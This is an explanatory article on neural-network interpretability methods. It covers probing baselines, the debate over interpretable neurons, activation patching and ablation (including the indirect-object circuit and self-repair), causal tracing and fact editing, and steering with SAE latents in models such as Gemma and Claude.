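Suppose labels for a trained network have an average score of 0.80, and 3 of 20 randomised networks do at least as well. Then $\hat{p}$ is 4/21, or about 0.19, which is weak evidence that training made a difference. If none of the 20 did as well, $\hat{p}$ would be 1/21, or just under 0.05.

The paper's own experiments apply this test to probes. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer of BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of the model in any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers. A third experiment used pythia-160m's representations of place names to predict where the places are. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation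 in location, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

BERT's activations can still contain information about sentiment despite these results. A word like "awful" suggests a bad review by itself, and this information survives a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what the trained layers add, and other claims need other baselines. For the claim that a latent controls the verb, for example, a more relevant baseline would be edits of the same size along random directions. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

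### The case for legible neurons

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) presented sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents as a clearer unit of analysis than neurons, many of which appear to activate on unrelated inputs. In late 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire argued that this view of neurons is mostly wrong.

In October, Nick Cammarata proposed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's response spreads during training from one thing to related things. He calls this a working hypothesis. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think they were unrelated. Cammarata had the initial idea for OpenAI's labelling project and helped find the circuit in an image model that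 became a standard example of superposition. He now believes that he and his colleagues misread that circuit.

Some of his evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. He reports that after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of them were interpretable. If a shortage of neurons had caused the original problem, improving the architecture alone shouldn't have fixed it.

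Cammarata gives rough figures from preliminary audits of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B. The figures appear to count a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and he did not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, the OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results are hard to compare because the models, tools and criteria all changed between them. Cammarata acknowledges that his result depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one considers a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active for other voyages and for steam engines.

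Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published Goodfire's more detailed results on 10 November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that passes each token through only some of its MLP blocks. They ask first what a neuron does, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. To find out, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output, then group similar cases into "modes". They report that most neurons have either one mode or one that matters far more than the rest, though they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

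This approach can reveal a shared purpose that isn't apparent from a list of texts. Cammarata found that some apparently unrelated activations of the Titanic neuron occurred where "boat" was about to come next. But the approach also makes it harder to define what counts as a single function. A neuron might raise the probability of "are" both after plural nouns and after "you". The effect on the output is the same, but "plural subject" would be the wrong label. Whether the neuron has one function or two depends on how much weight the researcher gives to the difference between the inputs.

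Three of the study's results test different parts of the case for neurons. In the first, an ablation, removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's experts raised its loss by 2.9%. This addresses the worry about weak activations, because if the model performs nearly as well without them, a label that describes only the strong ones may be good enough. But the loss is an average over tokens, so a small increase can hide serious damage to something rare. If the loss rose from 2.0 to 2.058 and the whole increase fell on 1% of the tokens, the model would assign the correct tokens there about 1/330 of their previous probability. The ablation also doesn't show by itself that neurons are better units than other directions. The random-direction baselines that Tigges and colleagues include are more relevant to that question.

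The second figure is 95% accuracy when a model uses a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text. This test is easy because random text rarely resembles the activating passages. Suppose a neuron responds only to door keys but is labeled "household objects", and the test contains 50 activating passages and 50 random ones. If the label fits all 50 activating passages and five of the random ones, the accuracy is still 95%, even though the neuron doesn't respond to other household objects, such as spoons and chairs. A harder test would use similar passages that don't activate the neuron, such as ones about cupboards or musical keys.

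The third figure comes from a more demanding test. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and had a model simulate its strong activations token by token from the description. Putting these simulated activations back undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. A description scores well only if it predicts how strongly the neuron fires, and errors count more when they affect the output more. However, the percentage covers only the recoverable damage. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and at most 0.06 of that could be recovered, recovering 73% would lower the loss by only 0.044. The test also can't distinguish between labels that predict the same activations on ordinary text, as "plural subject" and "a plural verb comes next" do in most sentences.

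Goodfire sells products based on interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that networks are easy to understand. Cammarata is also an author of both pieces. Confirmation from another group would make the results much more convincing.

Other recent findings on language models conflict with the claim that neurons are mostly clean, though they are not a direct response to Goodfire. *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, also from 2026, found that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept were consistently polysemantic. It also found that different concepts tend to activate the same neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. If so, a moderate activation may represent a second concept rather than a weak form of the first, and discarding it would lose information. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and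 Geva also start from evidence that neurons often encode several concepts, and they look for features in groups of neurons.

Even if Goodfire is right about neurons, superposition could still be common elsewhere in the network. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that people often confuse superposition with neuron polysemanticity. Pythia-1b has 64 times as many MLP neurons as residual stream dimensions, so the directions that the neurons add to the stream have to overlap, even if each neuron is easy to interpret. Researchers would still need some way to separate these directions to know what the stream carries at a given point.

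## Removing and replacing activations

A label summarises when a feature is active. To find out how the feature affects the output, a researcher has to change its value while the network runs. She can remove the feature (ablation) or replace its value with the one from another run (activation patching).

### Patching one latent

To patch the latent in the running example, she needs two prompts that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural and in as little else as possible. She uses "The keys near the cabinet" as the clean prompt and "The key near the cabinet" as the corrupted one, where "corrupted" only means that it calls for a different verb. She measures the result by the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm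 of the ratio of the two probabilities. The 2.1 from earlier is therefore this logit difference. The other numbers in this example are invented too.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break the procedure into three runs, which here would go as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the latent's value at "cabinet", which is 5. The logit difference is 2.1.
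2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The latent is at 0 and the logit difference is −1.9, so the model favors "is".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but set the latent to 5 at "cabinet" and let the later layers compute as usual. The logit difference is now −0.7.

The latent belongs to the SAE and not to the language model, so in the third run she has to edit the model's own activation. She adds the latent's decoder direction $d$, multiplied by the change she wants:

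$$\tilde{a} = a + (h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}})\, d$$

Here that means adding $5d$. The contributions of the other latents stay as they were, and so does whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. She can then express the result as a share of the gap between the two original runs:

$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{-0.7 - (-1.9)}{2.1 - (-1.9)} = 0.3$$

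Restoring the latent recovers 30% of the gap. She can also patch in the opposite direction, by running the clean prompt with the latent set to its corrupted value of 0. If this lowers the logit difference from 2.1 to −0.3, corrupting the latent removes 2.4 of the 4.0 gap, or 60%.

Ablation needs only one prompt. Zero ablation sets the latent to 0, which here gives the same logit difference of −0.3, because 0 is also the latent's value in the singular run. Mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference text. If half the reference sentences have plural subjects, the average is 2.5, and the logit difference might be 0.9. If all of them have plural subjects, the average is 5, so mean ablation changes nothing, even if the latent matters.

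In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) usually prefer patching because the choice of prompts controls what changes. For example, if a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, while patching in activations from the same sentence in Italian changes the language. Each patch finds components that handle the difference between its two prompts and misses those that treat both alike. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden can show where the model handles the leader's name, but it won't find a component that only registers that the answer should be a country.

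### Why restoring and corrupting can disagree

Restoring a clean value in a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether that value is sufficient to bring back the original behaviour, while corrupting it in a clean run (noising) tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show why the results can differ. Suppose components A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and one gate outputs "A and B" while the other outputs "A or B".

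| Gate | Clean output | Corrupted output | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 (no effect) | 0 (breaks the behaviour) |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1 (restores the behaviour) | 1 (no effect) |

Restoring A alone does not restore the AND gate's output, because B is still corrupted, so A is necessary but not sufficient. A is sufficient but not necessary for the OR gate, because B alone can produce the output. A researcher who only restores activations, or only corrupts them, will therefore miss A in one of the two cases.

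In the running example, the verb might depend on both a component that carries "plural" and another that marks which noun is the subject, like an AND gate. Or two components might each carry the subject's number, like an OR gate. The latent's invented scores, 60% for necessity and 30% for sufficiency, fit an AND gate better, because the latent has less effect when the rest of the run is corrupted.

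*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, states that if restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. The AND gate is a counterexample because its output depends on information carried by A, yet restoring A alone doesn't change the output.

A positive sufficiency result can also mislead by hiding the role of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved value already reflects the earlier steps of the clean run. Restoring the head alone has no effect, but corrupting each component in turn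 shows that the head is necessary too.

### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used ablation and patching to explain a whole behaviour of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model favoured the right name in 99.3% of them, and the average logit difference between the two names was 3.56.

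To remove a head, they replaced its output with an average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. Averaging over the original sentences would have caused the same problem as with the plural sentences above. One name occurs twice in every original sentence, so the average would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, which the model needs to find the answer.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what one component passes to a chosen later component and leaves other routes unchanged. Three heads had a large positive direct effect on the output. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it. To test the copying, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared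 with less than 20% for an average head. Earlier in the network, they found heads that keep the name movers from attending to "John", and before those, heads that detect that "John" has occurred twice. In all, they identified 26 heads in seven groups.

Patching also helped identify what the heads that detect the repetition pass on. Replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with a different repeated name in the same position hardly changed the logit difference. When the position signal was different, the replacement reduced the logit difference by almost as much as patching the next group of heads in the chain. These heads therefore seem to pass on where "John" first appeared, not the name itself.

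To test the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely its performance matches the full model's, they ablated every head outside it and left the MLPs alone. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They also tested completeness. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave both performing equally well. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that gave the largest gap, they found some for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit fails the hardest version of this test.

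If the explanation is right that the model works by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. Adding "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which the model favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

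When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead. They picked out the eight with the largest effect and called them "backup name movers". They also found two heads that consistently lower the correct name's logit, so the model does better without them.

### How much depends on the method

The 87% figure depends on choices that other researchers could reasonably have made differently. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit using variations of the method. They got lower scores when they replaced activations with values from another sentence instead of averages, and higher scores when they cut individual connections between heads instead of whole heads. Some variants scored above 100%, meaning the circuit favored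 the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others below 0%, meaning it favored the wrong one. The variant that best matched the original hypothesis had a median score well above 100%.

Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. The ratio of the averages is 2.25 to 2.5, or 90%. The average of the two ratios, 75% and 150%, is 112.5%. Wang and colleagues used the ratio of the averages. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores from the average of the ratios. They also found that scores varied widely between individual sentences, so a circuit with a good average score can still behave quite unlike the model on many sentences.

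Some of these differences arise because the choice of replacement value slightly changes the task on which the circuit is tested. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built to compute what share of the preceding characters are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection looks necessary, while patching from another input leaves it intact, so the connection looks irrelevant. Both results are correct. For the indirect object task, zero ablation suits researchers who want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation suits those who take that behavior for granted.

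Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacement values on a common scale. If $m$ is the midpoint between a feature's values on the clean and corrupted prompts, then setting the feature to $v$ is a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{h_{\text{clean}} - m}$$

A dose of 1 keeps the clean value, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the corrupted value. The latent has values of 5 and 0, so setting it to zero is a dose of −1, which reverses the information about number instead of removing it, as in Harding's test. For a neuron with values of 8 and 6, the midpoint is 7 and zero is a dose of −7, far outside the values either prompt produces. If zeroing this neuron has a large effect, we can't tell how much of it comes from losing the distinction and how much from the extreme value. Similarly, in Kshirsagar's chess model, deleting the reasoning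 vectors from the sequence did much less damage than setting them to zero.

**The corrupted prompt.** Some researchers create the corrupted run by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, which avoids the need for a matching prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in another name and found that the two methods identified different heads in the indirect object circuit. Noise also disrupted how the heads work. On ordinary prompts, the name mover heads gave "Mary" 58% of their attention on average. After a swap, they attended just as selectively to the other person, but with noise they gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention fully recovered the output after a swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49).

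The results also depend on which word the researcher changes. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", most methods found only one of the three name movers, but almost all methods found all three when they changed the two names at their first occurrence.

Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the correct answer can hide components that work against that answer. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the original correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Patching one of the two heads that oppose the correct name lowered it by 0.022, too little to stand out from the effects of patching other heads. Both heads stood out when the effect was measured by the logit difference, which has no such lower limit.

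Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model tends to even out its predictions. In the running example, the logit difference is −1.9 in the corrupted run. If a patch makes "are" and "is" equally unlikely, the difference becomes 0 and the score is 1.9 out of 4.0. The patch would seem to restore almost half of the original behaviour, even though the model might no longer be predicting a verb at all. Checking the two probabilities separately would reveal this.

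### Why a component can matter when removing it changes little

The name movers contributed much of the model's preference for "Mary", but removing them reduced that preference by only 5% because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues suspected that this self-repair comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the model's preferred word than before.

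One study measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred word. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and all the later layers react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, which is surprising because ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. This is partly because late MLP layers normally lower the preferred word's logit, and they lowered it less when an attention layer was ablated.

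Heimersheim and Nanda report that the compensation in this work was about 70% of the lost contribution. If an attention head directly added 2.0 to the logit difference between "are" and "is", ablating it would then lower the difference by only 0.6. A ranking by ablation effect would place this head below one that adds 0.8 and has no backup.

Under the interventionist definition, a component is causally relevant if changing it alone would change the output. A head with a perfect backup can meet this definition even though removing the head leaves the output unchanged, because the backup changes in response to the removal and so is not held fixed. To isolate the head's contribution, a researcher can remove it while holding the backup at its original value. She can also remove both. If removing either one alone changes nothing and removing both lowers the logit difference by 2.0, the two form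 an OR gate, and both are causally relevant.

It is less clear why self-repair happens. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the most systematic earlier study, by Rushing and Nanda, concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Normalisation is one contributor. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so removing one contribution can make the remaining ones larger. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether this could account for the backup heads by freezing the rescaling. The known backups became easier to distinguish from other heads, with the AUC rising from 0.941 to 0.983. Ablating other sets of three heads did about as much damage as ablating the original three but did not reveal the backups, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

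Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on at all. In their account, what looks like a backup is often a "counterweight", a component that always pushes against an earlier component's signal in proportion to its strength. On the dose scale, its contribution to the output is

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose and $\gamma$ is negative. Suppose own is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.5. In the normal run, with a dose of 1, the component contributes 0 and appears idle. At a dose of 0 it contributes 0.5, and at −1 it contributes 1. Someone who compares only the normal run with one ablation will see an idle component spring into action, although its contribution follows the same straight line throughout.

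They tested this on four models that had to judge statements true or false. Of 81 neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 by passing the signal on. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the formula, and all seven were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, but Ahmad and colleagues accept that other smooth curves might have done so too. They chose the 81 directions because their weights favored or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

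### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used patching to find where a model processes a fact, reasoning that this would be the place to change it. In a method that became known as causal tracing, they added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then restored the outputs of several neighbouring MLP layers at a time to see which layers brought back "Paris". In GPT-2 XL, restoring the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject had the largest effect.

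The location is less precise than it first appeared. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak, around layer 16, was two to five times as high when they added noise as when they swapped the landmark for another. Restoring five layers together also gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. The layers may do something together that none does alone, so the result applies to the group and not to any single layer.

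In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact in a model shows where to edit it. For each layer, they compared how strongly causal tracing implicated the layer with how well changing its weights replaced the fact. The tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit.

Tracing and editing involve different interventions. Tracing restores an activation and shows that information passing through a layer can bring back the old answer. Editing changes weights and succeeds if the model gives a new answer. Suppose layer 16 adds 3 to the logit of "Paris". An edit to layer 6 that adds 5 to the logit of "Rome" could change the answer even though layer 16 is unedited and still contributes to "Paris". So if restoring a layer's activation brings a fact back, it doesn't follow that the fact is stored in that layer or that the layer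 is the place to change it.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

An intervention can also have the intended effect because it changes far more than the researcher meant to. Replacing the entire activation for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo" will probably make the model place Paris in Japan. But it will probably also make the model say that people in Paris speak Japanese, so the result doesn't show that anyone has found a feature for the country.

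RAVEL, a benchmark that Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, measures whether changing a feature changes one attribute of an entity without affecting others. A researcher proposes a feature for one attribute, such as a city's country, and replaces the feature's value with its value from a run about another city. The cause score is the share of tests in which the model gives the other city's value for that attribute. The isolation score is the share in which its answers about other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

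| Intervention (invented figures) | Country changes | Other attributes stay | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Replace the whole activation | 96% | 4% | 50% |
| Replace a well-chosen feature | 80% | 90% | 85% |

An overall score of 50% is therefore no achievement, and the two parts are worth reporting separately. The isolation score also covers only the attributes in the test, so a feature could change an untested attribute and still score 100%. Methods that learn which subspace to patch can be trained to score well on both parts, which raises further questions about what they have found.

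For the latent in the running example, a similar test would check that patching it changes "are" to "is" without changing the verb's tense or what the sentence is about. If this held in both directions and over hundreds of nouns, the researcher could claim that, in sentences like these, changing the latent between 0 and 5 shifts the model's choice between "is" and "are" but leaves tense and topic alone. As in the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues, this would not show that she has found *the* mechanism.

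This experiment also leaves open whether the latent means "plural subject" or "the first noun is plural". The two labels differ in which sentences should make the network set the latent to 5. When the researcher sets it to 5 herself, she bypasses the step that computes its value from the sentence, so the later layers receive the same number whichever label is right.

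## Adding a feature and watching the output

In activation patching, a feature's new value comes from another run. In steering, the researcher chooses the value herself. She adds a direction $d$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $a$ and lets the later layers compute as usual:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha d$$

The direction added to the activations may come from an SAE latent, a probe, or the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts. A negative strength pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

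Steering can test a feature on inputs where removing it would do nothing. After "The key near the cabinet", the latent in the running example is already at 0, so ablation leaves the logit difference between "are" and "is" at −1.9. Adding the latent's direction with a strength of 5 is the same edit as the earlier patch, and it raises the difference to −0.7. The researcher can also try higher strengths. Suppose a strength of 10 raises the difference to 0.5, so the model favors "are", and a strength of 40 makes it write "are are are are".

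Suppose also that the latent never rises above 8 in ordinary text. The researcher can then make the model choose the wrong verb only by setting the latent to a value that the network never produces on its own. At its usual value of 5, the latent influences the choice of verb but doesn't determine it. A feature that has a large effect under steering can therefore play only a modest role in ordinary processing.

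### Input features and output features

Features that respond to a concept in the text often don't make the model write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both properties for SAE latents in two Gemma-2 models. They first found the 20 tokens that each latent's direction would favor most if it went straight to the model's output step, a shortcut known as the logit lens.

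The input score uses the token with the highest activation in each of a set of sentences that strongly activate the latent. The score is the share of these tokens that are also among the latent's 20 tokens.

For the output score, they steered with the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," at ten times the activation of whichever latent was most active. They took the highest-ranked of the latent's 20 tokens and computed

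$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p$ is the token's probability. The output score is the value of $P$ with steering minus its value without. The bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top of a large vocabulary, so the score is roughly the probability that steering adds.

One latent in layer 8 is most active on forms of the word "primary", which are also the tokens at the top of its list. Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues steered with it on a prompt beginning "She saw a", a low strength had no visible effect, and a high strength made the model write "school" over and over. A latent in layer 22 for forms of "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl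 with messy hair.

Adding the "primary" latent led the model to write "school" rather than "primary". As Arad and colleagues point out, the model continued as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers may therefore be using the latent as information about the current word, as its label would lead us to expect. A low output score shows that the label doesn't describe what the latent makes the model write, but the label may still be right about what the latent represents. Similarly, a latent that means "plural subject" should raise the probability of "are", not of "plural" or "keys".

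In a sample of 100 randomly chosen latents from every layer, those in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Only a few latents scored high on both, and these often promoted words that commonly accompany their top tokens. For example, steering with a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses". Latents in the middle layers scored low on both. Since both scores depend on a list of 20 tokens, they can easily miss a latent whose role is more abstract.

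### How steering with latents compares with simpler methods

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether a method can bring a given concept into a model's answers. It scores each answer for the presence of the concept, for fluency and for following the original instruction, then combines the three so that a failure on any one lowers the total sharply. Arad and colleagues compared the published results for Gemma-2-9B with their own:

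| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from examples of the concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
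| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1, same rerun | 0.546 | 0.470 |

In AxBench's original results, steering with SAE latents worked less well than steering with the difference between two average activations, and prompting worked better than every form of steering. Arad and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to how AxBench chose the latents, and report that filtering latents by output score makes steering two to three times as effective.

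Filtering accounts for only part of the increase in scores. At layer 31, the score rose by 0.330, but 0.247 of that came from the rerun before any filtering. The paper suggests that the rerun may have used different instructions, or that the language model grading the answers may be inconsistent. The filtered averages also exclude every latent that failed the filter, so they cover fewer concepts than the results for the other methods.

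They ran a second test on 50 short prompts, counting how often the steered text contained any of a latent's 20 tokens. The average rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 per text to between 1.1 and 1.4 when they kept only latents with output scores of at least 0.9. Keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference. These results show that a latent's effect on one neutral prompt helps predict its effect on others. This isn't a test of whether the latents' labels are right, because the output score uses the same 20 tokens.

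The success of prompting matters a lot to someone who only wants to control the model, but changing the prompt doesn't help identify which direction carries the concept.

### Labels that fit the input but not the effect

The clearest cases come from artificial languages, where researchers know which quantities a model has to track. Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on languages with fixed grammars. One language consisted of arithmetic expressions in which each operator comes before its operands. To finish an expression correctly, the model has to track how many parts are still missing.

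Researchers found an SAE latent that was active exactly when one part was missing. If the model relied on this latent, setting it high should make the model stop after one more part. But on sequences that needed four, one, two and eight more parts, the model wrote the correct number of parts every time, whether they set the latent to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum. In a language resembling simple English, they set a latent that was active only on adjectives to a range of values, which had essentially no effect on the mix of nouns, verbs and adjectives that the model wrote.

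The arithmetic model's answers were almost always valid, so it must track the missing parts in some way. Other latents may encode the same count, just as a backup head can take over when another head is removed. Or the model may use a more detailed count, and this latent reflects only one of its values. Someone who looked only at the latent's activity would see that it fits the label almost perfectly, and would have no reason to expect that changing it does nothing.

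Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, looked for similar mismatches in Llama 3.1 8B. Some latents behaved as their labels suggested. With one labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", the model's favorite drink changed from a margarita to coffee. Others did not:

- A latent labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". Steering against it in a sentence about a funeral made the model avoid "coffin" and use "casket" instead. Its effect fits its activity, but both concern the letters "coff" and not the drink.
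- With a latent for tennis at a strength of 1, the model's favorite sport changed from baseball to soccer. It changed to tennis only at a strength of 2.
- A latent labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and stronger steering did not produce a pigeon.

These are individual examples, so we can't tell from them how common such mismatches are. Chance could also explain the tennis result. Ronge and colleagues generated text by random sampling with a fixed seed, and one sample can't show how much each word's probability changed. The probability of "tennis" might have risen from 2% to 10% even though the sample contained "soccer". The coffin result is harder to attribute to chance, because the latent's activity and its effect both suggest the same correction to its label.

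A more systematic comparison suggests that labels are a usable guide to control, though not the best one. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) returned to the task of completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They first used their knowledge of the task to build reference directions for editing the model's activations. For example, the direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. They then tried to make the same edits with SAEs by removing one latent and adding another.

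Makelov and colleagues chose the latents either by how well their activity matched a label such as "the indirect object is Mary", or by how close the edit brought the activation to the one from the target sentence. They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same word as it did when they patched in the target sentence's real activation. Standard SAEs did much worse than the reference directions. Two newer types came close, especially with latents chosen by the second method.

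Even an accurate edit may not isolate one attribute, because an SAE could have a separate latent for every combination of names and word order. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the activation each edit removed. The newer SAEs did well with edits of moderate size, but they had been trained on sentences from the task itself. Standard SAEs did worse when trained on general text than when trained on the task.

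### Changing what Claude has in mind

The best-known success is from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. Ronge and colleagues retell another example from that work, in which the model normally advised walking to a nearby shop. When the researchers held a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum, the model advised walking across the bridge.

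In both cases the latent's activity and its effect fit the same label, which is better evidence than either alone. But the strengths were far outside the normal range, and a model doesn't normally claim to be a bridge just because the text mentions one. These results show that the researchers could control the topic, but they are weaker evidence of what the latents do at ordinary strengths.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, changed intermediate steps in the reasoning of newer Claude models. To find directions, they estimated how a small change to a layer's activation affects the final activation at the same position and later ones, then averaged this over a thousand prompts:

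$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial a^{(\text{final})}_{t'}}{\partial a^{(l)}_{t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying the model's output matrix by $J_l$ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation with a large component along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "spider" at the current position or a later one.

To replace one concept with another, the researchers measured how much of each concept's direction the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, it answered "Soccer". After they swapped the amounts for "Soccer" and "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". This result is not very surprising, because the researchers had chosen the directions for their effect on what the model says.

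Changing a feature is more informative when the model's answer is a different word from the one the researchers changed. After "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model normally answers "8". Exchanging its internal representations of "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to "6", although neither the prompt nor the answer names either animal. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, these exchanges produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

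The same exchange can also affect several computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across a wider set of questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the exchange would change the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

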